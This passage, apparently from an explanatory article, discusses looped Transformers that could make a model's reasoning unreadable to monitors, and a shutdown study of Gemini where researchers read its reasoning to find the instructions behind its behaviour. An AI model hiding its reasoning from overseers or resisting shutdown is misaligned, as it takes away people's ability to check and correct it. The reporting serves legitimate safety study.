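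Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly so that they can compute more between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard on monitorability.

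Tests that change the situation and count the agent's actions would still work after such a development. The percentages in the shutdown study don't depend on anyone reading Gemini's reasoning. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda came to suspect the instructions by reading that reasoning, and without it they would have had to guess what to change.
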